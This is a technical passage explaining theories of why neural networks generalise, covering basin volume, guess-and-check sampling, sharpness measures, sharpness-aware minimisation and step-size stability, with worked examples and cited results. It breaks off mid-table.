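Many weight settings compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have more of them. Suppose the absolute-value network also has outgoing weights, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1. The output is a1·relu(w1·x) + a2·relu(w2·x), and the four weights have 81 possible settings. Of these, 29 give zero for every input, 10 give relu(x), and only 2 give the absolute value. Either unit can compute relu(x) alone, with the other unit in any of the five settings that make it output zero, but the absolute value requires both units.

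Buzaglo and colleagues use this redundancy to bound p. They assume that a narrow teacher network gives the correct labels and that guess-and-check searches over the weights of a wider student network of the same depth. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero.

With one hidden layer and no biases, the student matches the teacher if some of its units copy the teacher's units and the rest have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those silenced units can be anything. If there are d inputs, k* teacher units and k student units, a copy fixes only d·k* + k weights, so

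log(1/p) ≤ (d·k* + k) · log Q.

With 100 inputs, 5 teacher units, 1,000 student units and four possible values per weight, the right-hand side is about 2,080. If a copy of the teacher had to fix every weight in the student, the right-hand side would be about 140,000. The number of examples needed therefore depends mainly on the teacher's size, but it also grows with the student's width. In deeper networks, this growth is modest if each unit has a scaling factor that can switch it off, and larger otherwise.

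Nobody knows whether narrow teachers exist for real data. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would account for a 25% error by ResNet50 on ImageNet if a network with about 159,000 weights could label the images perfectly. They cannot check whether such a network exists, because standard training might fail to find it.

With continuous weights, exact copies of the teacher network have zero volume, because some weights must take one precise value. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, instead count copies whose weights are slightly off but whose outputs stay within a small tolerance of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher has width w and depth d, and a ReLU student of width W and depth D is drawn at random from those that fit n training examples. The student's error then exceeds the tolerance on at most a fraction of about w·d·W·D/n of new inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

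Their analysis also covers wrong labels, which the student still has to fit. If a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong and the depth grows suitably with the training set, the bound becomes about W·ε. This bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in W is wrong, a strict condition for a wide network.

Experiments also show that random networks tend to compute simple functions. According to Pakman and colleagues, Mingard and colleagues (2025) showed that the probability of drawing a function can fall roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. When they put the networks into a regime that weakens this tendency, the networks generalised worse.

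A preference for simple functions need not favour the intended rule. The narrow-teacher theorem compares labels only on the training distribution. If a shortcut feature predicts every label there, a network that computes the shortcut also counts as a teacher, and it may be narrower than any network that computes the intended rule. Pakman and colleagues object on related grounds to treating volume as the basic explanation, because whether a solution generalises depends on the test data, whereas simplicity bias is a property of the network and the distribution of its random weights.

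### Measuring a single basin

Guess-and-check is impractical for large networks, but researchers can estimate the size of one basin at a time. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) compared basins around good and bad minima in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They obtained the bad minima by adding mislabelled examples to the training set, as Wu and colleagues had done.

On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, a ResNet-18 reached 97.1% test accuracy after ordinary training and 28.2% after training with the mislabelled extras. Both versions fitted the original training set perfectly.

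The basin here consists of nearby weights at which the training loss stays below a cutoff. Let r(u) be the distance from the minimum to the edge of the basin in direction u. In a network with n weights, the volume is

V = B · E[ r(u)^n ],

where B is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 and E is the average over all directions. The formula divides the basin into narrow cones that meet at the minimum, and the volume of a cone of length r is proportional to r^n. Huang, Emam and colleagues used a Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces the average over all directions with an average over 3,000 random ones.

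On SVHN, the good basins came out at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than the bad ones. A basin's volume scales as its width raised to the number of weights, so a modest difference in width becomes an enormous difference in volume. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of the ResNet-18 used for CIFAR-10, a basin 9% wider in every direction has over 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume.

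The power n also makes the estimate unreliable, because the average depends almost entirely on the longest directions, which random sampling almost never finds. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) show in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that the estimate is, with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too small.

They explain the error with an ellipsoidal basin. Its true volume depends on the geometric mean of its radii along the main axes. The distance from the centre to the edge in a random direction is almost always shorter than that mean, and the square of this distance is close to the harmonic mean of the squared radii. With 1,000 weights, half the radii equal to 1 and half equal to 10, a typical volume estimate is about 350 orders of magnitude too small.

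Taking more random directions barely helps. Large overestimates are very unlikely, however, since the probability of overshooting by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m. The estimate is therefore a dependable lower bound, and the larger of two estimates for the same basin is almost certainly the better one. Scherlis and Belrose make three changes to the method:

- **More samples in flat directions.** They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P with determinant 1, which stretches it towards the flatter directions. They measure r along the result and divide r^n by the nth power of the length of P·u, which corrects for the uneven sampling. The Adam optimiser's record of squared gradients shows roughly which directions are flat. They compared several choices of P on a small network and treated the largest estimate as the most accurate.
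- **Probability in place of plain volume.** They measure how likely random starting weights are to fall in the basin. Plain volume can be infinite, because a weight attached to a pixel that is always blank can change without limit.
- **Behaviour in place of loss.** A point belongs to the basin if the network's predictions there stay close to those of the trained network.

By one estimate, random starting weights for Pythia 31M, a small language model, would fall in the trained model's basin about once in 10^360,000,000 draws.

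Scherlis and Belrose also repeated the comparison with mislabelled examples, using an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. The network trained with mislabelled examples again ended in a smaller basin, whether or not they sampled flat directions more often. Until about step 30,000, however, it had the larger basin, which they attribute to slower learning.

This evidence supports the hypothesis only weakly. Scherlis and Belrose's estimates are lower bounds, and they do not know how close these are to the true volumes, so a larger estimate does not guarantee a larger volume. The comparison is also somewhat one-sided, because a network that fits extra wrong labels has to meet conditions that an ordinary network does not. The size of one basin also does not determine the total volume of bad solutions, which may occupy many basins. On a small artificial dataset, Huang, Emam and colleagues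 found bad minima close to every point they checked along a training path.

Even if we knew the exact volume of each basin, we could predict the result of training only if gradient descent reached basins roughly in proportion to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose find this plausible when comparing different basins, but not when comparing regions within one basin, because gradient descent settles along steep directions much faster than along flat ones.

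### Guess-and-check against gradient descent

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2022), after running guess-and-check on small image classifiers with at most a few dozen training examples. They compared the networks it found with those trained by stochastic gradient descent at similar training loss, adjusted for the size of the weights. They found similar test accuracy in both groups and so concluded that the architecture is the main cause of good generalisation and the optimiser's bias a secondary one.

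In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) trace this result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce large scores, so the loss is nearly zero as soon as the network classifies the training examples correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes, and training stops while the boundary is still close to the examples. Standard initialisation uses smaller weights in wider layers, which leaves enough gradient for the margin to keep growing.

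The scale of the weights makes no difference to guess-and-check, because rescaling a layer's weights leaves the decision boundary of these networks unchanged. Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks from stochastic gradient descent and 2,000 from guess-and-check that all perfectly separated 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, stochastic gradient descent averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, stochastic gradient descent rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

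Comparing networks at equal adjusted loss still does not support the original conclusion. With proper initialisation, stochastic gradient descent reaches losses that guess-and-check rarely reaches, so few networks from the two methods can be compared. After only one pass through the data, the two methods have similar losses, but stochastic gradient descent is still more accurate at each level of loss.

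Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Extra width improved stochastic gradient descent but left guess-and-check mostly unchanged, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Extra depth made both methods worse to a similar degree, which suggests that the architecture causes the decline.

These experiments used two classes and at most 32 training examples, because guess-and-check quickly becomes too slow. A classifier that labels each image by a coin toss fits 32 examples about once in four billion attempts.

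### Width and depth in a case open to proof

Alexander and colleagues get round this limit by proving theorems about matrix factorisation. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The network is a product of weight matrices,

W = W_d · … · W_2 · W_1,

sometimes with an activation function between them. Its depth is d, and its width is the size of the inner matrices. The unknown matrix has low rank, which means that it combines only a few simple patterns. The test is how well W predicts measurements that the training data leave undetermined.

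As the width grows, guess-and-check's chance of a low test loss approaches that of a single random draw made without looking at the training data. With Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. This happens because each entry of W is a sum of many random terms, so in the limit the entries become independent Gaussian variables. The training measurements then carry no information about the test measurements.

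Earlier work proved that gradient descent from small starting weights succeeds for two linear layers and suitable measurements. In that case, gradient descent is provably better than guess-and-check.

Depth has the opposite effect. For linear layers with normalised Gaussian weights, the chance that a random fit generalises badly shrinks at least as fast as 1/d. Multiplying many random matrices together makes one singular value much larger than the others, so the product is close to rank one. The theorem assumes that the unknown matrix also has rank one, which random draws therefore already approximate. It does not cover unknown matrices of higher rank, where the same bias towards rank one might make generalisation worse.

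Alexander and colleagues found both trends in experiments on 5-by-5 matrices with 15 measurements. The trends also appeared with leaky ReLU, a version of ReLU with a small slope for negative inputs, although the theorems do not cover it.

The width theorem holds guess-and-check to a fixed level of training loss, so it leaves open whether a stricter level would restore generalisation at any given width. It is compatible with the narrow-teacher result, because the number of examples in that result's bound grows with the student's width, and for a fixed training set the bound guarantees nothing once the student is wide enough. The depth theorem is harder to reconcile with Peleg and Hein's image classifiers, in which depth made guess-and-check worse, though they do not claim that depth is always harmful.

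### Counting solutions for larger training sets

Yang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, found strong support for the hypothesis. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang's team used a method from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space lies at each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, the largest share of the low-loss space contained networks that performed about as well as those trained with carefully tuned stochastic gradient descent, or better. In one example, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

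Two related studies support the same conclusion. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, trained a small network to classify points arranged in spirals and found that the solutions with the most volume at zero training error had very high test accuracy. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) tested robustness to memorising new, noisy data. Networks sampled according to volume kept about 95% test accuracy on an arithmetic task afterwards, while those trained with a version of Adam fell to about 75%.

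Pakman and colleagues noticed that the experiments against the hypothesis used tiny training sets and those of Yang and colleagues used large ones. They tested training sets of sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. The images came from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Every weight in their networks was either −1 or +1, so the volume of a set of solutions is the number of solutions in it.

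The smallest network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings, too many to list. Guess-and-check would also take too long with ten classes and hundreds of images. Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed for counting the states of a system at each energy. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm starts with the same guess for every g and a factor f of about 2.718, then repeats four steps:

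1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine.
2. Calculate the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by f, and record the visit.

The third step steers the search away from pairs of accuracies that seem common and towards those that seem rare. If the estimates were exactly proportional to the true counts, the search would visit every pair equally often. Whenever the visits are nearly even, the algorithm replaces f with its square root, which makes its corrections finer, and starts counting visits again. It stops when f is almost 1. To save time, Pakman and colleagues ran several searches over overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange weight settings.

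A weight setting chosen at random from those that fit every training image almost always has a test accuracy close to one typical value, and the spread around that value narrows with more training data. For the base network on MNIST, the typical accuracy is 28.5% with 30 training images, whereas gradient descent reaches 58.7%. With 600 images, the figures are 75.0% and 88.5%. The table shows gradient descent's lead in percentage points in each case.

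| Images | Network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST | Wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The gap is smaller at 600 examples than at 30 in every row, but it never closes, and for the deeper network on MNIST it widens again after 300. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

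Part of the narrowing comes from the choice of measure, because a gap in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. The ratio of their errors is higher at 600 examples than at 30 on MNIST, but lower on Fashion-MNIST. For the base network on MNIST, a random fit makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the same network's ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The other two networks show the same pattern.

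Here the wider network improves random sampling in five of the six comparisons with the base network, whereas Peleg and Hein saw almost no effect from width. Pakman and colleagues attribute such differences to the particular networks and datasets.

Their networks have weights that are always −1 or +1, so gradient descent cannot change them by small amounts as it does in ordinary networks. The training method instead updates a second, continuous set of weights and converts it to binary values for the predictions. The counts are also slow, and the longest run at 600 examples took 645 hours. We can therefore only extrapolate about whether random fits would catch up with gradient descent on a training set the size of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images.

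## Flat minima and sharpness-aware training

The size of a basin depends on how quickly the loss rises around its minimum. Sharpness measures that rise directly and takes much less computation to estimate than volume. Many researchers have proposed that training generalises well when it ends at a flat minimum, and some have designed training methods to find such minima.

### Three measures of sharpness

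The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the empirical risk, with one row and one column for each weight. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of directions at right angles to one another. Researchers commonly measure sharpness in one of three ways:

- the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction;
- the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues;
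- the worst rise within a radius r, which is the maximum of R(w + v) − R(w) over all shifts v of length at most r.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) relate these measures in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. At a minimum, if r is small, the worst rise in loss is about ½·r² times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Adding random noise of standard deviation r to every weight raises the loss on average by about ½·r² times the Hessian's trace. Away from a minimum, the worst rise depends mainly on the slope, so it no longer measures curvature.

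### Why flatness might help

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that flat minima correspond to simple networks, because a short message is enough to describe their weights. If the curvature for one weight is λ, an error of δ in that weight raises the loss by ½·λ·δ². Reducing the curvature a hundredfold therefore allows an error ten times as large for the same rise in loss, so the weight needs one fewer decimal digit. A network that fits the data and has a short description is less likely to have memorised the data.

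The other argument is that the loss rises less at a flat minimum when the data change. New data give a slightly different loss surface, as if the training surface had shifted. If the shift moves the minimum by 0.1, the loss at the old weights rises by 0.005 when the curvature is 1 and by 0.5 when it is 100. For a classifier, flatness means that the decision boundary can move a little without crossing training examples. The argument assumes that the shift is equally large at flat and sharp minima, which need not be true.

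Early measurements supported the idea. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues found that training with large batches ended at sharper minima and gave worse test results than training with small batches. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues reported a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation across many small image classifiers. Dziugaite and colleagues objected the same year that Jiang's method can hide cases where a measure fails to predict generalisation.

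### The same function at different sharpness

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues raised the more basic objection that sharpness depends on how the weights represent a function, and that many weight settings represent the same function.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows the problem. It outputs a·b·x, and training fits it to the input x = 1 with label y = 1, using the loss (ab − 1)²/2. Every pair with ab = 1 is a global minimum and computes the same function, y = x. At these minima, the Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a², and both off-diagonal entries are 1. Its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b², so its trace equals its largest eigenvalue.

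| Minimum (a, b) | Trace | Worst rise within radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.011 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.50 |

The second minimum is about 50 times as sharp by every measure, but the two would perform identically on any test set. ReLU networks have the same freedom because of their scaling symmetry, so any good minimum can be made arbitrarily sharp. Flattening has a limit, however, and in this model the trace never falls below 2.

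Another problem for classifiers trained with cross-entropy is that scaling up weights that separate the training data flattens the loss without moving the decision boundary. In the two-weight classifier, the trace of the Hessian is 0.98 at (1, 0) and 0.033 at (5, 0), although both give the same boundary. The trace is also 0.033 at (1, 2), where the boundary is different. The loss depends only on w1 + 2·w2, so the sharpness does too, and it doesn't indicate which feature the classifier uses.

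### Measures that ignore rescaling

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses the first objection by making each shift proportional to the size of the weight. One version allows every weight to change by up to a fixed percentage. If the limit is 10%, the worst change takes (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) and (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.11). The product of the weights is 1.21 in both cases, so the loss rises by 0.022 in both.

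Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured sharpness after dividing the network's scores by their spread across the classes, to remove the effect of scaling up the classifier. They then tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error rise together, and a weak one, that at least the flattest models generalise well.

They first compared 56 vision transformers (transformers that classify images) trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. Adaptive sharpness did not identify the better models. Without the correction for score size, the flattest models tended to have the highest test errors.

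A second comparison used 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Almost all of them had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not predict their ImageNet errors, but the flatter models consistently did worse on drawings, sketches and deliberately difficult photographs. Andriushchenko and colleagues connect this to the step size. Larger steps led to flatter minima but also changed more of the features that CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset, and those features made it robust.

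The third comparison used 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one test designed to expose shortcuts, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. The rank correlation between sharpness and error was at most 0.04 on every test, where 1 means identical rankings.

Those models were large and had not all fitted their training data closely, so Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test under conditions closer to the early studies. They trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, flatter networks generalised better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they corrected for the size of the scores. For the transformers, it was −0.68 without the correction.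 Many transformers had the same test error even though their sharpness differed by a factor of ten.

In these runs, sharpness predicted the step size better than it predicted the test error, which could explain the early successes. Batch size, step size and momentum all change how noisy training is, and the noise can affect both flatness and test error. A study that varies only these settings may find that flatness and test error are correlated even if flatness has no effect on test error.

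### The right measure depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the failures with a linear model in which each feature's weight is a product of two trainable numbers. With suitable scaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the sizes of the feature weights, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. The sum is a good guide to generalisation when only a few features matter, because it tends to be lower for solutions that ignore the rest. The largest weight is a better guide when every feature matters a little. In an experiment with 200 features, 90% of them irrelevant, the two measures could rank the trained models in opposite orders. Even the measure suited to the data had a rank correlation of only about 0.8 with test loss.

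In the network from the shortcut example, with score u1²·x1 + u2²·x2, the intended rule is the flattest of all the perfect fits, although gradient descent from small weights favours the shortcut. With the loss (score − 1)²/2 and the training point (1, 2), the trace of the Hessian at a perfect fit is 4·u1² + 16·u2². This is 4 for the intended rule, u = (1, 0), and 8 for the shortcut alone, u = (0, 0.71). Dinh's objection does not apply here because the weights cannot be rescaled against each other without changing the score.

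As before, the result depends on the size of the features. With the training point (2, 1), the flattest fit uses the shortcut alone. Under adaptive sharpness, which multiplies each second derivative by the square of its weight, the flattest fit for (1, 2) instead gives both features an equal share of the score. Its boundary contradicts the intended rule on 15% of directions.

### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

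Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a training method that Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its aim is to minimise the highest loss near the current weights:

minimise over w: max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of R(w + v).

Finding the exact maximum at every update would take too long. SAM approximates the loss near w by a sloping plane, whose highest point within the radius lies straight uphill. Each update then has three steps:

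1. Compute the gradient at w, and set v = r·∇R(w)/‖∇R(w)‖.
2. Compute the gradient again at the uphill point, w + v.
3. Return to w and apply the second gradient there: new w = w − h·∇R(w + v).

The method needs two gradients for each update, one after the other, so an update costs about twice as much as ordinary gradient descent.

In the a·b·x model, gradient descent with small steps leaves a² − b² almost unchanged, so a run that starts near (10, 0.1) stays near it. SAM uses the gradient at the uphill point, which does not vanish near a minimum, so each update moves the weights across the curve of minima and slightly along it. This multiplies a² − b² by about 1 − 2hr². With h = 0.001 and r = 0.1, the trace halves after roughly 30,000 updates, and the weights continue towards (1, 1). SAM therefore finds a much flatter minimum here, but the learned function is the same.

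SAM often improves test accuracy on real tasks. Because flatness doesn't reliably predict generalisation, several groups have looked for an explanation in how SAM affects a network's features.

### Better representations of the harder feature

Gradient descent tends to neglect a hard feature when an easier one already predicts the label. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, tested whether SAM does the same. They used four image datasets in which two features predict the label. In Waterbirds, for example, waterbirds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land.

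To measure how well the trained network represented each feature, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on its last hidden layer, using balanced data in which the two features were unrelated. The table shows the probes' average errors over four runs.

| Images | Harder feature | Easier feature, SGD | Easier feature, SAM | Harder feature, SGD | Harder feature, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
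| CelebA faces | Gender | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| Digits joined to photographs | Photograph | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Digits joined to clothing | Clothing | 5.8% | 0.3% | 11.6% | 10.5% |

SAM gave a lower error for the harder feature in every collection. The improvement is clear for the faces and for the digits joined to photographs, but in the other two it is within the variation between runs.

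To find the cause, Springer and colleagues built a small problem with an easy feature, whose classes a straight line can separate, and a hard feature, whose classes form two interlocking spirals. The network processes the features separately, multiplies each output by its own weight, and adds the results. They also simplified SAM so that it shifts only these two weights uphill. This shift reduces the easy feature's weight by a larger proportion than the hard feature's, which changes the gradient in two ways.

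- Examples that the easy feature already fits regain some influence. Their loss is higher at the shifted weights, so they contribute more to the gradient, and the hard feature has more examples to learn from.
- The hard feature learns faster relative to the easy one, because the gradient that reaches each feature's part of the network is proportional to its outgoing weight.

Springer and colleagues then added each effect separately to ordinary training. Each improved the hard feature, and together they matched the simplified SAM. The two effects therefore account for the whole benefit in this small problem, and the flatness of the final minimum is not needed to explain it.

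A better representation does not mean the trained classifier uses the intended feature. The probes learned from balanced examples labelled for the feature being probed. Someone who has such examples can retrain the last layer and benefit from SAM's representation, but a classifier trained only on the original data may still rely on the shortcut.

### Does SAM strengthen simplicity bias?

Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that SAM strengthens the bias towards simple solutions. They ask which minima would hold training in place if it started slightly to one side of them. The step size limits the curvature at which gradient descent can settle, and SAM makes the limit stricter. If the norm of the gradient is treated as a constant c, a direction with curvature λ behaves under SAM as though its curvature were

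λ + (r/c)·λ².

With r/c = 0.1, a curvature of 1 becomes 1.1, while a curvature of 20 becomes 60.

With random batches, stability also depends on how much the examples curve the loss in the same directions, which Chang and Khanna call coherence. If a network memorises by giving each training example its own hidden unit, the examples curve the loss in unrelated directions, so coherence is low and the minimum is less stable. A network that reuses units across examples has higher coherence. Chang and Khanna construct solutions with equal traces that use different numbers of input features, and show that those using fewer features are more stable, an advantage that SAM increases.

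The evidence is limited to small networks and behaviour close to a minimum, and it only partly fits the theory. In a two-layer ReLU network, increasing SAM's radius to 0.1 reduced the number of directions needed to describe the learned features from 6.2 to 5.6, which suggests a simpler solution. The theory predicts that SAM favours coherent solutions, but coherence fell from 134 to 66.

The two papers also use "simple" in different senses. Chang and Khanna contrast simple solutions with ones that memorise examples or use irrelevant inputs, while Springer and colleagues contrast them with ones that learn a second useful feature. Chang and Khanna's labels depend on the product of two inputs, so their data contain no second predictive feature for SAM to learn. SAM could both discourage memorisation and encourage a network to learn several features that many examples share.

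### Minor features first

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, show that SAM's preference can change during training. They analyse SAM with very small steps on a single training point. One of their examples is the point (1, 2) with label +1, which gives the same conditions as the two-weight classifier. For a linear classifier, SAM approaches the same maximum-margin boundary as gradient descent.

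Adding a layer changes the path. Suppose the network outputs a1·b1·x1 + a2·b2·x2, with all four weights starting at the same positive value. Write p1 and p2 for the two products. Apart from a factor that affects both features equally, the growth rate of each product is

2·x·(1 − r·x/n),

where x is the feature's value in the training point and n = √(2·(p1 + 4·p2)) grows with the weights. Gradient descent corresponds to r = 0, so the larger feature always grows faster. Under SAM, the term in brackets penalises the larger feature more, especially when n is small. The table gives the growth rates for r = 1.

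| n | Growth rate for x1 | Growth rate for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| 2.5 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 2.67 |

If all four weights start at 0.7, the classifier trained with SAM relies more on x1 until the training loss falls to about 0.0003, and then more on the shortcut, x2. When the training score is 2.9, its boundary contradicts the intended rule on 21% of directions, compared with 31% for gradient descent at the same score. Moon and colleagues prove that if the loss goes to zero and the direction of the products converges, SAM ends at the same boundary as gradient descent. Here, that boundary uses x2 alone. If the weights start too small, they shrink to zero and the network learns nothing.

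SAM helps in this example because the intended feature is the minor one. With the training point (2, 1), the same process would favour the shortcut early in training. Moon and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits and mapped the pixels that influenced its predictions. SAM gave more weight to faint and background pixels than gradient descent did, and these pixels are not obviously useful for recognising a digit.

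### A flat minimum that generalises badly

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, prove that flat minima are not guaranteed to generalise, even for convex losses and a very strict definition of flatness, which requires the loss to be exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the minimum.

In their construction, each of the m training examples is a random list of 2^m zeros and ones. The model has one weight w_i for each position i in the list and one extra weight, e. Its loss on an example z is

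½·max(0, √(Σ z_i·w_i² + e²) − ρ)².

A weight affects the loss only on examples that have a 1 in its position. The chance that a given position contains a zero in all m examples is 1/2^m, but there are 2^m positions, so at least one of them does with a probability of about 63%. Three solutions then fit the training data perfectly:

- **A flat one that generalises badly.** Set the weight for the unseen position to 1 and all others to 0. The training loss is zero there and everywhere within a distance ρ. But half of all new examples have a 1 in that position, and with ρ = 0.1 the average loss on new data is about 0.20.
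- **A sharp one that generalises perfectly.** Set e to ρ and all other weights to 0. The loss is zero on every possible example, but increasing e by δ raises it by ½·δ².
- **A flat one that generalises perfectly.** Set every weight to 0.

Flatness does not distinguish the first solution from the third. The training algorithm might still reach the good one, so Schliserman and colleagues also study algorithms that search for flat minima. They build a related problem in which a version of SAM that finds the exact worst nearby point reaches a flat minimum with a large loss on new data. In other problems, standard SAM stops at a sharp minimum or generalises badly. Ordinary gradient descent with a suitable step size has optimal guarantees for convex, smooth losses of this kind.

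These are worst cases in which the number of weights grows exponentially with the number of examples, so 20 examples require more than a million weights. The two algorithms fail only when the radius is larger than the truly flat region. Schliserman and colleagues do not claim that SAM usually does worse than gradient descent.

Wen and colleagues found a related failure in a small neural network in 2023. Their inputs were lists of +1s and −1s, and the label was the product of two entries. Such inputs are the corners of a cube, so a hidden unit with a bias can cut off one corner and respond to that example alone. Some of the flattest networks memorise the data this way and generalise badly. SAM still found networks that generalised well in their experiments, so something other than a low Hessian trace must explain its success, but they had no proof of what it was.

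### When the flattest fits do generalise

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) show in *Flatness and Generalization* that flatness can guarantee generalisation under narrower conditions. They study two-layer networks on data with standard Gaussian inputs and labels that depend on only a few directions of the input (a multi-index model). They measure sharpness by the trace.

Rescaling can flatten a minimum only so far, just as a² + b² can fall no lower than 2 when ab = 1. One response to Dinh's objection is therefore to calculate the lowest trace that any rescaling of each network can reach, and to compare networks by that value.

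Their first result concerns networks that fit the training data with hidden units pointing almost entirely away from the directions that determine the labels. For ReLU, the lowest trace of such a network is at least about √n times the lowest possible bound, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rescaling cannot make these bad fits as flat as the best ones, although it can make a good fit arbitrarily sharp.

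The second result is that every fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalises. It requires further conditions:

- the labels are a sum of functions that each depend on one direction;
- a network of the same type, with bounded outgoing weights, can approximate the labels very closely;
- the hidden layer has at least twice as many units as there are examples;
- the noise in the labels is very small.

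The last condition is strict. With 1,000 examples, 2,000 hidden units and labels of typical size 1, the noise must be below roughly 0.001. The theorem also covers only fits close to the flattest, not moderately flat minima, and it does not show that SAM or gradient descent reaches the flattest fits.

Vardhan and colleagues argue that the two counterexamples do not apply because they depend on inputs with discrete values. This is right for Schliserman and colleagues' construction, since a Gaussian input is never exactly zero. The argument is less convincing for Wen and colleagues' network. The theorem assumes as many examples as input dimensions, and with that number of random points, each one is always a corner of the shape they span, so a hidden unit with a bias can still isolate it. Vardhan and colleagues give a better answer when they extend their proof to networks with biases and find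 that the flattest fits set the biases to zero.

Their experiments used 500 examples with 100 inputs and 5,000 hidden units. The flattest solution generalised in most settings the theory covers, but not for a ReLU network learning a function of a single direction. The Gaussian data, like the data in the teacher-student problems, contain no shortcut features. When two features predict the label equally well, as in the network with squared weights, the flattest fit can follow either the intended rule or the shortcut. On small datasets, the sharper minima can even be the ones that generalise well.

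## How the step size changes which features are learned

Ordinary gradient descent avoids sharp minima, even though it isn't designed to find flat ones. If the loss curves too sharply around a minimum for the step size, each update overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side, so training cannot settle there.

### The stability limit

Take a direction in which the loss has curvature λ, and let x be the distance from the minimum along it. Near the minimum, the slope of the loss is λ·x. With step size h, one update therefore changes x to

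x − h·λ·x = (1 − hλ)·x.

The distance shrinks only if 1 − hλ lies between −1 and 1, so λ must be below 2/h. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a loss whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in another. At a step size of 0.09, each update multiplies the error in the steep direction by −0.8. At 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and after 20 updates the error is 38 times as large. The error in the other direction shrinks at both step sizes, but growth in the steep direction alone makes training diverge.

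A larger step size does not change the loss landscape, but training can settle at fewer of its minima. Sometimes this makes no difference to the learned function. In the a·b·x model with a step size of 0.1, training can settle at the minimum (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), and both minima give the same function, y = x.

In the network with squared weights, u1²·x1 + u2²·x2, the step size affects which function training can settle on. With the training point (1, 2) and half the squared error as the loss, the sharpness of a perfect fit is 4 for the intended rule and 8 for the shortcut alone. Training can settle at the shortcut only if the step size is below 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, only fits closer to the intended rule are stable, and above 0.5 no perfect fit is stable.

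The table shows how often the final boundary contradicts the intended rule when both weights start at 0.01.

| Training point | Very small steps | Step size 0.4 |
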